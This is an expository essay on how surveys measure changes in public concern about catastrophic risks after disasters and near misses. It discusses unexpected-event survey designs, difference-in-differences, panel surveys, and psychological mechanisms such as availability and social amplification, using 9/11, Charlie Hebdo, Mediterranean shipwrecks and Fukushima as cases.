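# How Disasters and Near Misses Change Public Concern about Catastrophic Risk, and How Long the Change Lasts

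## What changes after a disaster and how surveys record it

Public concern about catastrophic risk consists of people's fear of very large harms, the attention they give them, and their demand for protection from them. These harms include nuclear accidents, pandemics, mass-casualty terrorism and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Concern usually jumps after a disaster or a narrow escape, then partly fades. How much of the change lasts, and in which attitude, matters because governments often pass safety laws and create new budgets while voters are frightened, and those laws and budgets then have to survive years when voters are paying attention to other things.

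How long public concern appears to last after a disaster depends heavily on which question a pollster asks. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. By June 2009 only 1% did, according to *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009), a report by the American polling company Gallup. But in the same month 83% told Gallup that the country still needed the security measures it had introduced after the attacks, and 36% were still worried that terrorists might harm them or their families.

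A risk is catastrophic when a single event or connected series of events could kill very large numbers of people or disable the institutions a society depends on. Human extinction is the most extreme case. Nobody can survey the reaction to an extinction, so the evidence has to come from smaller events: the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters of the same autumn, and COVID-19. Of these, only COVID-19 killed millions. The anthrax letters killed five people, but they are relevant because they alerted the public to biological attack, a hazard whose worst case is far worse than the harm that occurred. It is uncertain how well findings from these events apply to extinction risk, because people were reacting to things that had already happened and that they could watch on television, whereas with extinction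 they can react only to warnings, partial disasters and near misses.

### Four attitudes that go by the name of concern

Pollsters measure at least four different things here, and news reports tend to run them together.

Perceived risk is how likely or how severe a person judges a harm to be. In the months after September 11, Gallup asked Americans how likely they thought "further acts of terrorism in the United States over the next several weeks" were, with answers from very likely to not at all likely. Worry is how troubled a person says they are by a harm. Gallup measured it by asking how worried people were "that you or someone in your family will become a victim of terrorism". Gallup's *Attack on America* gives the wording of both questions.

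Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds. Surveys usually measure it with an open question, with no list of answers to choose from. Gallup (2026) still asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Support for preparedness is approval of spending, rules or restrictions meant to prevent a harm or limit its damage. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

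An event can change one of these without changing another. The trend tables in Gallup's *Terrorism* let us compare perceived risk and worry during and after the autumn of 2001. Each figure below is the total for the top two answers, "very" and "somewhat".

| Date of poll | Further attacks likely | Worried for self or family |
|---|---|---|
| September 21–22, 2001 | 66% | 49% |
| October 5–7, 2001 (two polls) | 83% | 59% |
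| October 19–21, 2001 | 85% | 43% |
| November 2–4, 2001 | 74% | 39% |
| July 18–20, 2003 | 40% | 30% |

Worry about terrorism fell 16 points within two weeks in October 2001, while perceived risk did not change. Over the next 21 months, perceived risk fell 45 points and worry only 13. The October surveys alone would have suggested that fear fades quickly while perceived risk persists. In *Public Concern About Terrorism at Post-9/11 Low*, Carlson also described the drop in worry as the less dramatic one in July 2003, and thought the end of heavy fighting in Iraq and a lower official alert level had probably helped to calm people.

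Worry fell in October 2001 even though people still expected an attack. They may have expected retaliation because the United States had just begun military operations in Afghanistan, yet felt fairly safe at home because the attack could come anywhere in a country of 285 million people, though this is a guess. Gallup asked about the likelihood of an attack anywhere in the country over a few weeks, but about worry for one family with no time limit. Some of the split in the table therefore comes from whose danger people had in mind. It would be fairer to compare the worry question with one like YouGov's, which asks Britons to rate the chances that they, a family member or a good friend will be killed or wounded in a terrorist attack.

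Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only weak correlations between worry and perceived risk, even when both measures referred to the same hazard. He attributes this to risk ratings calling for an intellectual judgment, while worry tends to be an emotional reaction. Lee, Lemyre and Krewski also measured the two separately, along with uncertainty and control, in a national telephone survey of Canadians. Their respondents rated terrorism as a lower threat than other hazards, but as more uncertain and less controllable, so a single question about the size of the threat would have missed a good part of what they thought about it.

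*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* gives partly conflicting evidence. The study gave similar questionnaires to 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. It attributes differences in how much action people wanted largely to worry, and differences in worry largely to their probability judgments. This link is tighter than the one Sjöberg found, but the samples were small and not very typical of the public. If the result holds more widely, worry is the attitude to track when studying demand for safety measures.

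It can't be the whole explanation, because 83% still supported the security measures in 2009, when worry had fallen well below its peak. That figure needs some caution, though, because Gallup asked whether to keep or drop existing measures, and it is easier to agree to keep an arrangement than to create one. There is also no earlier reading to compare it with, since the measures didn't exist in 2000.

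Salience differs from the other three because it is relative. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so issues compete for their attention. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October. It fell because people were naming terrorism instead, not because the economy had improved, and by February 2002 it was back at 40%. (People can name more than one problem, so a rise in one issue doesn't require an equal fall in others.) Similarly, a disaster can drop off the list because a recession has started, even if nobody feels any safer.

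Changing the question's wording doesn't fix this. Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers to the "most important problem" question with answers to a "most important issue" variant and found them strikingly similar. Both mostly followed how bad a problem seemed at the time. Salience is also a poor measure of support. In *Preferences, Problems and Representation*, Jennings and Wlezien (2015) compared "most important problem" answers with public preferences on government spending over time and found that the two matched poorly.

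Polls on AI from the autumn of 2026 show how much the four readings can differ at one time. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured independent safety standards. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. In Gallup's September table, 1% named the "advancement of computers/technology" as the top problem. The pollsters asked different questions, and Gallup may well count some answers about AI under another heading, such as jobs, but recoding those answers could not plausibly raise its 1% to 73%.

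### Baseline, initial rise and lasting shift

To show how fading concern is calculated, suppose a pollster asks people in a river valley whether they worry about a dam failure. A month after this first poll, a dam bursts.

| Reading | Time relative to the burst | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one month before | 30% |
| 2 | one week after | 60% |
| 3 | three months after | 50% |
| 4 | one year after | 40% |
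| 5 | two years after | 40% |

The baseline is the level before the event, 30%. The initial rise is the peak minus the baseline, 30 points. By the fourth reading the series has levelled off at 40%, so the lasting shift is 10 points, a third of the initial rise. The other 20 points were temporary, and their half-life is the time they take to shrink by half, about three months here. If the dam had cracked but held, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have become a disaster but did little or no harm. The initial rise after a near miss is calculated the same way, but it may be zero or negative.

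In real survey data, the true peak may fall between two polls, and two equal readings at the end of a series are weak evidence that it has levelled off. Researchers also have to choose a baseline. Gallup's last reading of worry about terrorism before September 11 was 24%, in April 2000, but it had been 42% in April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing. A researcher who treats 24% as normal will find a much larger lasting shift than one who averages the readings from the 1990s.

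Sampling error can also produce an apparent change between polls. Gallup gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way for a sample of 995 people and 5 points for a sample of about 500. Those margins apply to a single poll. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so two samples of a thousand must differ by about √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two samples of 500 must differ by about 7 points.

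Polls can easily miss a small change in concern after a near miss. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried and failed to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253 on its way to Detroit. Two weeks earlier, Gallup had found that 39% of Americans were worried about terrorism (Mendes, *Prior to Bomb Scare, Worry About Terrorism at 39% in U.S.*). Its next poll, in January 2010, found 42%. If both samples had about a thousand people, a rise of 3 points could easily be sampling error, so we can't tell from these two polls whether the failed bombing raised worry slightly or not at all.

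### Asking the same people or new ones

Most long-running poll series, including Gallup's on terrorism, are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. They can measure net change in the population, which is what all the numbers above are, but not which people changed. If 40% of the valley is worried at both the fourth and fifth readings, perhaps nobody's level of worry changed. Or perhaps 15% of residents calmed down while a different 15% became worried, say because they had just bought a house by the river. The lasting shift is the same in both cases, but the politics are quite different, because a stable group of worried residents is easier to organise than a changing one.

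Panel surveys, such as Pew Research Center's large American Trends Panel, interview the same people repeatedly, so researchers can tell those two cases apart. However, members drop out, and those who leave may be less interested than those who stay. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also make members more attentive to the subject than other people are. The biggest difficulty for disaster research is that a panel set up in response to a disaster has no baseline, and asking people afterwards how worried they used to be is a poor substitute. Sometimes an event strikes while interviews are already under way, and researchers can use an unexpected-event design, which compares people interviewed just before the event with those interviewed just after.

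### Changes that come from the questionnaire

All of this assumes that a change in answers reflects a change in opinion. Pew Research Center describes a good trend measure as a question asked with the same wording and format over time. If pollsters change either, the results can jump even when opinions haven't changed.

Differences in question wording are easily mistaken for changes in concern. Gallup (2015) reported that in March of that year, some 75% of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about the possibility of terrorist attacks in the United States. In June, 49% were very or somewhat worried about terrorism affecting themselves or their family. Worry had risen on both questions since the previous time each was asked, but treating the two figures as a trend would suggest that it had fallen 26 points in three months.

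Question order can have a similar effect. Suppose a pollster normally asks about worry early in the interview, but after an attack adds ten questions about it and puts them first. Respondents will then have spent five minutes thinking about the attack before they reach the worry question. Some of the initial rise in worry will come from the new questionnaire, and it will disappear when the pollster drops the extra questions. That fall looks the same as the public calming down. The open question about the country's most important problem is especially vulnerable, because respondents can easily name whatever topic came up a minute earlier.

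The survey mode, meaning telephone, web, mail or face to face, also matters. People may answer differently to a live interviewer than when alone with a screen, a difference Pew Research Center (2015) calls a mode effect. Pew measured it in an experiment that compared telephone and web answers to 60 questions of the kind it usually asks. If a pollster studying a disaster moves from telephone to web between the baseline and the first poll after the event, the mode effect becomes part of the measured initial rise. If the move comes ten years later, the effect becomes part of the measured lasting shift, where it is harder to spot because researchers are no longer looking for sudden changes.

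That second case is a current problem because many pollsters have moved from telephone to web surveys. Pew Research Center drops its older telephone figures when it has good evidence that they are not comparable with its web figures. Otherwise it continues the trend line with a warning to readers. Gallup has committed to continuing its trends for as long as possible, while acknowledging that telephone surveys are getting harder and more expensive.

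Holding the mode constant also has a drawback. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about Gallup's presidential approval ratings, lists the characteristics on which Gallup weights its samples, such as age, education, race and region, and raises the question of whether this weighting is enough to correct for nonresponse. If people who still answer the phone are calmer or more anxious than others of the same age, education and region, weighting won't remove the difference. If that difference has grown over twenty years, a series can drift even when its wording and mode stay the same.

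## How researchers isolate the effect of a single event

A pollster can keep the wording, question order and mode the same and still misjudge how a disaster changed public opinion. The effect of an event on worry is the difference between how worried people are afterwards and how worried the same people would have been on the same day if the event had not happened. Researchers cannot measure that second level of worry, so they use a stand-in for it, and their methods differ mainly in the stand-in they choose.

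The easiest stand-in for what concern would have been without the event is the last poll before it. In the dam example, 30% of the valley's residents were worried a month before the burst and 60% a week after it, so a newspaper would probably attribute the whole 30-point rise to the burst. *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) divides the error in such a comparison into four parts that sum to the total. The table applies this division to the valley, with invented numbers.

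| Part of the measured change | What happened in the valley | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | The dam burst | +23 |
| Trends and other events | Worry was already rising after a wet winter, and a documentary about old dams came out the same month | +4 |
| Different people | The second sample happened to include more people living by the river | +5 |
| Anticipation | Some residents had seen cracks before the first poll, so the baseline was too high | −4 |
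| Misreporting | After the burst, some calm residents claimed to be worried because indifference looked callous | +2 |
| Measured change | | +30 |

The pollster observes only the figure of 30. Because the errors can offset each other, correcting one of them may make the estimate worse. Correcting only the baseline would give a rise of 34 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Bertoli and colleagues show that quotas, which pollsters use to get the same mix of people in both samples, can increase the total error for a similar reason. They also cite work by Singh and Tir (2023) in which threatening violent events made people more inclined to give socially acceptable answers, which is a reason to include the misreporting row.

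### Splitting one survey in two

The unexpected-event design avoids some of these errors by using a single survey. A big face-to-face survey can take months. If a disaster strikes partway through, the people already interviewed become the control group, and those interviewed later become the treatment group. Researchers often leave out interviews from the day itself because they can't tell who had heard the news. If the date of a person's interview is unrelated to their opinions, the two groups would have answered alike, on average, without the disaster, so the difference between their answers measures its effect.

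*Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of this kind. The oldest date from 1969, and one of them is about the assassination of Martin Luther King.

The simplest version of the design subtracts the control group's average answer from the treatment group's. A fuller version fits a regression that allows for a trend on each side of the event:

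Y = α + β₁T + β₂d + β₃(T × d) + error

Y is a person's answer, such as worry on a scale from 0 to 10. T is 0 for people who answered before the event and 1 for people who answered after it. The variable d counts days, with 0 for the first day after the event and negative numbers for earlier days. β₂ is the daily trend before the event, and the constant α is what the average answer would have been on day 0 if that trend had continued. β₁ is the jump from that average on day 0, and β₃ is the change in the daily trend after the event.

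Suppose worry in the valley is flat at 3.0 until the dam bursts, jumps to 4.5 the next day, and then falls by 0.05 a day. The regression gives β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −0.05. With the same number of interviews each day, subtracting the average before the burst from the average after it gives 1.0 if interviews continue for 20 days and 0.5 if they continue for 40. Two studies of the same event can therefore report effects of different sizes without either containing a mistake. Measuring how the effect fades requires the regression with slopes, but it estimates the jump less precisely because that estimate depends heavily on the people who answered close to the event.

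The coefficient also depends on how many people heard the news. If 80% of the treatment group knew about the burst, and knowing about it raised worry by 1 point, the measured gap would be 0.8 points. This is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone who had the chance to hear the news, including those who didn't hear it. Muñoz and colleagues recommend interpreting the result this way whenever it is unclear whether people knew about the event, but only one of the 44 studies did so.

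Bertoli and colleagues go further and define the treatment as living through the event, so somebody who never heard of it counts as treated but unaffected. This seems the better definition for research on public concern, because politicians want to know how the whole electorate reacted, including people who don't watch the news.

### Two assumptions and the ways to check them

The first assumption, excludability, is that the date of the interview affects people's answers only through the event. It fails if something else happened at the same time. The 2016 attack in Nice, for example, took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in French political attitudes that week could have come from either. The assumption also fails if opinion was already changing, or if somebody timed the event for its political effect, as a newspaper might when publishing a scandal.

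The reactions that an event sets off, which Muñoz and colleagues call collateral events, are harder to deal with. They include government statements, criticism from the opposition and news coverage. After a reactor accident, people may hear a minister's reassurances within hours, and a survey can't easily separate the effect of those reassurances from the effect of the accident. The estimate is still useful, but it reflects both the accident and the government's response, so it may not apply in a country whose government responds better or worse.

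The other assumption, ignorability, is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to the answers they would have given without the event. Survey organisations rarely interview people in random order. Retired people tend to be at home at the first visit, while people with jobs may need five visits. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, a large academic survey, people who needed more contact attempts answered later in 18 of 21 countries (17 if we hold the United Kingdom to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance). If a disaster happens late in the fieldwork, the treatment group, meaning the people interviewed after it, therefore contains a larger share of busy and reluctant people.

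Researchers can't prove either assumption directly, but they can look for signs that it doesn't hold. The counts in the table come from the 44 studies in the review.

| Check | Warning sign | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | The two groups differ in age, education, region or similar traits | 33 |
| Narrower windows | The effect disappears among people who answered close to the event | 17 |
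| Unrelated questions | Answers also shift on a subject the event should not touch | 13 |
| Earlier trend | Answers were already moving before the event | 11 |
| Other years or places | The same jump appears where the event could not have caused it | 9 |
| Non-response | Refusals change, or different kinds of people refuse | 8 |
| False dates | A jump appears on an earlier date when nothing happened | 6 |
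| Awareness | Related issues do not rise among the country's most important problems | 6 |

Three-quarters of the studies tested whether the groups they compared were balanced, but that test can only detect differences in characteristics the survey measured. Only six repeated the analysis with a false event date, which can reveal a problem even when its cause is unknown.

Stecher's master's thesis in statistics, *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* (2026), focuses on the routes interviewers take. On April 2, 2015, gunmen from the Somali group Al-Shabaab killed 148 people at Garissa University College in Kenya while the polling company Ipsos was in the middle of an 11-day face-to-face survey. Interviewers in such surveys often finish one area before moving to the next, so people interviewed before an attack may live in different areas from those interviewed after it. This matters a great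 deal in Kenya because ethnicity varies by region and strongly predicts how people vote.

Some groups of people may be interviewed only before or only after the event, leaving nobody to compare them with. Stecher found that dropping these groups and adjusting for measured differences improved the comparison but did not necessarily remove the bias. Stecher concludes that most unexpected-event studies are ordinary adjusted comparisons rather than natural experiments. Their one advantage over other adjusted comparisons is that researchers can often see the order of the interviews and check whether the same method finds an effect on dates when no event occurred.

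I find this persuasive for face-to-face surveys with short fieldwork in divided countries.

It applies less to random-dial telephone surveys, because interviewers don't follow a route, although people who are hard to reach still tend to answer late.

### The Charlie Hebdo attack

Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the attack on the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Gunmen killed twelve people in Paris at about 11:30 on January 7, 2015, while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France (October 31, 2014 to March 3, 2015). The researchers chose satisfaction with the national government, rated from 0 to 10, as the outcome because people often rally behind their leaders after an attack.

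Across the full sample of 1,867 people, those who answered after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied than those who answered before it, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. The researchers therefore kept only people who answered within 20 days of the attack, which made the groups more alike and roughly matched the period when the attack dominated French news. This left about 300 people, of whom only some 115 had answered before the attack. The researchers reweighted those people to resemble the ones who answered afterwards, allowed for differences between regions, and estimated an effect of 1.07 points.

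The estimate passed most of the checks. Trust in the European Parliament and views on redistribution did not shift noticeably, and satisfaction with the government did not rise by a similar amount in four other rounds of the survey that were under way on January 7. The researchers chose not to use other countries as a comparison because an attack like this can also change attitudes abroad.

The false-date check is weaker than it looks. Treating December 20 as the date of the attack produced a reassuringly small change of −0.21, but the standard error was 0.50. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.8, so the check could have missed an earlier shift almost as large as the raw effect. Satisfaction also fluctuated from day to day before the attack, so Muñoz and colleagues advise against relying on any single day.

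More than two million people marched in Paris on January 11, with the country's leaders at the front. The 1.07 figure includes any effect the march had on opinion.

### When the event changes who answers

A disaster can change who agrees to an interview, which can make a poll show a change in concern that didn't happen. Suppose 30% of people in a valley are worried about dams, and that worried and calm people are equally willing to talk to a pollster. Then a dam bursts. Nobody's opinion changes, but worried people now want to talk about dams, so 60% of them agree to an interview, compared with 40% of calm people. Worried people now make up (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 39%, of the sample, so the poll shows a 9-point rise. Weighting by age and region won't remove this error.

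A poll can also understate the effect if it misses the people with the most reason to worry, who may be in hospital, staying with relatives or tired of journalists. In extreme cases, interviewing stops altogether. *Unexpected events and causal inference*, a blog post by Erik Gahner Larsen, mentions a study by Jakiela and Ozier in which a post-election crisis halted interviews for more than two months.

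Contact records help to show whether an event changed who agrees to be interviewed. In the *Charlie Hebdo* study, 11% of attempted interviews ended in refusal both before and after the attack. Different people may still have been refusing, so Muñoz and colleagues also compared the refusers from the two periods. The survey organisation had no access to official data on them, but interviewers had noted their apparent age and sex and the condition of their homes, and these had hardly changed. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't show whether the refusers' opinions of the government differed.

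### One shipwreck and fifteen more

Even a study that passes every check covers only one event in one survey. In 2023, Charitopoulou and Cavalli used the unexpected-event design to study a 2013 shipwreck off the Italian island of Lampedusa, in which many migrants drowned. They found that Italians became more favourable to immigration by 1.04 points, a fifth of the whole scale. The estimate had a standard error of 0.42 and was based on fewer than 250 respondents.

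A replication in the journal *Political Science Research and Methods* (2025) tested whether this held for other shipwrecks. The researcher listed all 49 Mediterranean shipwrecks between 2014 and 2022 that killed more than 100 people, then kept the 15 that met three conditions: the shipwreck happened during fieldwork for the European Social Survey, at least 500 interviews took place within a week of it, and no other such shipwreck occurred in the following week. Setting the rules in advance stops a researcher from trying several events and reporting only the one that showed an effect.

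Of the fifteen shipwrecks, only one, near Tripoli in March 2017, had a statistically significant effect (0.24, with a standard error of 0.11). With fifteen independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, so one significant result is about what we would expect if shipwrecks had no effect. Pooling all 101,940 responses gave an estimate close to zero, as did pooling the 2,471 responses from the two Italian samples that were large enough to use.

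Small studies of single events miss most modest effects and exaggerate the ones they find, and the original study was open to both problems. An estimate normally has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. The study's standard error was 0.42, so its estimate had to be at least 0.82 from zero. If the true effect had been 0.2, a survey of that size would have detected it only about 8% of the time, and the estimate would then have been at least four times too large. The probability of detecting a real effect is called statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which for an effect of 0.2 would have required roughly 8,000 respondents.

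Lampedusa may still have moved Italians. It received far more coverage than most shipwrecks, and its effect seems to have faded quickly. But in the replication, the estimated effect of a shipwreck with that much coverage was less than a tenth of the original figure.

Other published studies may have the same problem. Frese (2024) collected 1,095 estimates from unexpected-event studies and found signs that many insignificant results had gone unpublished. Larsen accepts the pattern but suspects it arises instead because researchers pick events that got a lot of attention and ignore those that nobody expects to matter. Either way, published effects are larger than those of a typical event. This probably distorts research on near misses the most, since few people would think to study an event after which nothing seemed to change.

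Researchers can repeat the test for shipwrecks and for terrorist attacks, where a meta-analysis now pools many studies, but there have been too few reactor meltdowns to do the same. A single poll after a single AI incident deserves the same caution as the Lampedusa study.

### Comparing places

Another way to account for trends is to compare people the event affected more with people it affected less. In this method, called difference-in-differences, researchers subtract the change in the less exposed group's opinions from the change in the more exposed group's opinions over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, explains the key assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the event.

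Suppose a similar dam in a neighboring valley holds. Worry rises from 28% to 38% there and from 30% to 60% in the valley that floods. The difference-in-differences is (60 − 30) − (38 − 28) = 20 points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both valleys equally, such as the wet winter or the documentary, and the valleys don't need to start at the same level of worry.

However, people in the second valley also saw the flood on television. If the wet winter caused their 10-point rise, 20 points is the right answer. If the flood caused it, the real effect in the first valley was 30 points, and the method has subtracted part of that effect. The survey data alone can't distinguish these cases. If the trends were parallel, the method reliably measures the extra effect of living close to the disaster.

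Comparing countries raises the same difficulty. After a reactor accident, a researcher might compare a country that has nuclear plants with one that doesn't, but people in both countries watched the same explosions. Countries also have different governments, newspapers and elections, any of which can make public concern change differently in the months after an accident. Several surveys from before the accident help because they show whether concern had been following the same trend in both countries, though they can't show that it would have continued to do so without the accident.

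### Following the same people

A panel survey avoids the problem of different samples, at least among people who stay in it, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. But Bertoli and colleagues point out that people who answered the same questions two weeks earlier may remember their answers and repeat them to seem consistent. If a fifth of respondents do this and the true average effect is 5 points, the panel will show about 4. A longer gap between surveys reduces the repetition but leaves more time for other events to affect the answers.

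They propose giving each person two different questionnaires in random order, one before the event and one after, so that nobody answers the same one twice. Researchers have to know the date of the event in advance, so this method works for a summit or a debate but not for a disaster.

A panel is more useful when the disaster strikes during one of its waves, as Bargsted (2025) argues in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, using Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum as the example. Researchers can still compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after it, but they also know what both groups said in earlier waves. If the late group was already half a point more worried a year earlier, they can subtract that half point, which is difference-in-differences again. They can also check whether people who refused to answer after the event had been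 calmer or more anxious than those who answered. Germany had a panel running when the Fukushima accident happened.

Bargsted adds that later waves allow researchers to examine how long an effect lasts. They do, but the comparison changes. Suppose that people who answer before a dam bursts average 3.0 for worry and those who answer after it average 4.0. A year later, both groups average 3.6. The closed gap doesn't show that the effect has gone, because by then the first group has lived through the burst too. Researchers can still measure the rise from 3.0 to 3.6, but that is a before-and-after comparison, which includes the effects of a year's worth of other events.

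### Why later years are harder than the first days

The unexpected-event design works best when the groups surveyed before and after the event answered within days of each other, because the earlier answers are then a reasonable estimate of what people would have said later if the event had not happened. After five years, those answers are no longer a reasonable estimate, and no unexposed group remains to provide a new one.

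A simple model illustrates how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that influences other than the dam push worry up or down by a typical 2 percentage points a month, and that each month's push is independent of the last. The typical drift over n months is then 2 × √n points. That is 2 points after one month, which is small compared with an initial rise of 30, but about 15 points after five years (2 × √60), which is larger than the valley's lasting shift of 10. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because a bigger sample measures the drift more precisely without showing what caused it. Real opinion may drift less than this, particularly if it tends to return to a normal level, but then the researcher has to know what that level is.

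Researchers who compare near and distant places can keep an approximate control group for longer. But people move, and those who leave after a flood may be the most frightened. Panels also lose members over the years. Statisticians can partly correct for this by linking the changes between overlapping waves, so that someone who stays for only two or three waves still contributes, but they also need a group that the event affected less.

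Narrow windows, however, miss effects that take time to develop. A person may start to worry about dams only after a public inquiry publishes its findings, and a study that ends after 20 days will not record that change.

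## Why concern rises after a disaster

When a dam bursts, people in the valley may worry more for several reasons at once. They can now picture the flood. They have learned something about how well the owner maintained the dam. Their neighbours talk about little else, and some are furious. A poll measures only the combined effect of these causes, so researchers have mostly studied them separately.

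### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names, such as those of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, and the average list had about 12 of the famous names but only about 8 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

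Heavy news coverage can make a disaster easier to recall, as fame did for those names. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing an overturned car briefly makes an accident seem more likely, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war does the same for nuclear war. They offered both as familiar experiences, not as experimental results. The film is the more relevant example for catastrophic risk because nobody can remember a nuclear war, so people may judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine a series of events that leads to one.

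People also misjudged real hazards in a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and others, summarised in Read the Sequences' *Availability*. They thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. News coverage probably explains part of this, since murders get more of it than suicides.

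Imagining a disaster isn't always enough to raise perceived risk. *A Terrible Future*, an experiment with about 220 participants, found no significant difference in perceived risk among people who had imagined a terrorist attack in different ways or not at all, even for the kinds of attack they had imagined. The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. Unlike an imagined attack, a real one is also evidence that attacks can happen, so surveys taken afterward can't easily separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of attacks being easier to recall.

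Availability can also limit concern. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they should worry about. A moderate disaster might therefore make people prepare for another like it but do little to make them prepare for one ten times worse.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and what an accident signals

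A reactor accident that kills nobody can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills dozens, and ease of recall does not explain why. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, attributes much of the difference to the kind of hazard involved. Slovic and his colleagues had asked students, members of two civic groups and risk experts to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on all nine. Raters saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

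Slovic found that people's ratings of hazards fall into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new or poorly understood, or whose harm is delayed. Dread better predicted how risky people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

An accident also has what Slovic called signal value, which is what it implies about future harm. People already know that trains crash, so one more crash has little effect beyond the victims and their families. But a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that the operators don't understand or can't control the system, in which case people should expect more accidents, perhaps worse ones.

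In four experiments in *The Risks We Dread*, people's fear of a disaster rose when the expected number of deaths went from 10 to 100, but not significantly when it went from 100 to 1,000. Participants read that a disease, a release of poisonous fumes or an earthquake would kill that many people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 and 100 deaths and fell by 0.04 points between 100 and 1,000. The second change had a standard error of 0.54, so a real increase of nearly a point could have gone undetected in that experiment alone, but the same pattern appeared in all four. If it holds for larger numbers, a warning about a million deaths may frighten people hardly more than a warning about a thousand.

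### Social amplification

Most people learn about a reactor accident from journalists, officials and friends, each of whom passes on some details and leaves out others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) call such people and organisations amplification stations, and argue that they can strengthen or weaken public reaction to a risk.

Suppose an engineer reports a 1-in-1,000 chance that a cracked dam will fail this year. A newspaper quotes the engineer alongside an expert who thinks the danger is greater. A reader then tells a neighbour that experts disagree about whether the dam is safe, without mentioning the probability. Dispute is one of four features that Kasperson and colleagues say can make information amplify concern. The others are the volume of information, how dramatic it is, and the symbols it brings to mind, such as a mushroom cloud.

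The public's response can then have further effects. Residents may protest or sell their houses, and regulators may tighten the rules, all of which makes more news. Kasperson and colleagues call these effects ripples. When Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French competitors at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of producer. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest stages of operation.

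The same process can reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious risks that attracted little public interest.

"The Social Amplification of Risk" describes its contribution as a framework and not yet a full theory, which is a weakness. If a station (a person or group that passes on information about a risk) can either amplify or weaken a message, almost any public reaction fits the framework unless researchers predict the direction beforehand. The framework still suggests that people far from an accident can become nearly as concerned as people close to it.

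Japanese survey data fit that prediction. Hagen, Opejin and Pijawka (2022), in *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time*, asked people how concerned they were about the safety of nuclear technology in Japan, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2013, two years after Fukushima, the average was 4.02 in the Tohoku region, which includes the plant, and 3.88 in the rest of the country. In 2016 the averages were 3.73 and 3.66. But the tables include no averages from before the accident, so the similar levels don't prove that concern rose by similar amounts in both areas.

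Distance did matter after September 11. In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked Americans to judge the probability of events such as being injured in a terrorist attack in the next 12 months (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). The answers differed between people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center and those who lived farther away, but estimates for routine risks, such as other violent crime, did not. The results may differ from the Japanese ones because the American question was about personal danger, while the Japanese question was about safety in the whole country.

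### Availability cascades

Neighbours can also take each other's worry as evidence of danger. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a chain reaction in which people express a belief and others hear it often enough to find it plausible, and then repeat it. A striking event usually starts the process.

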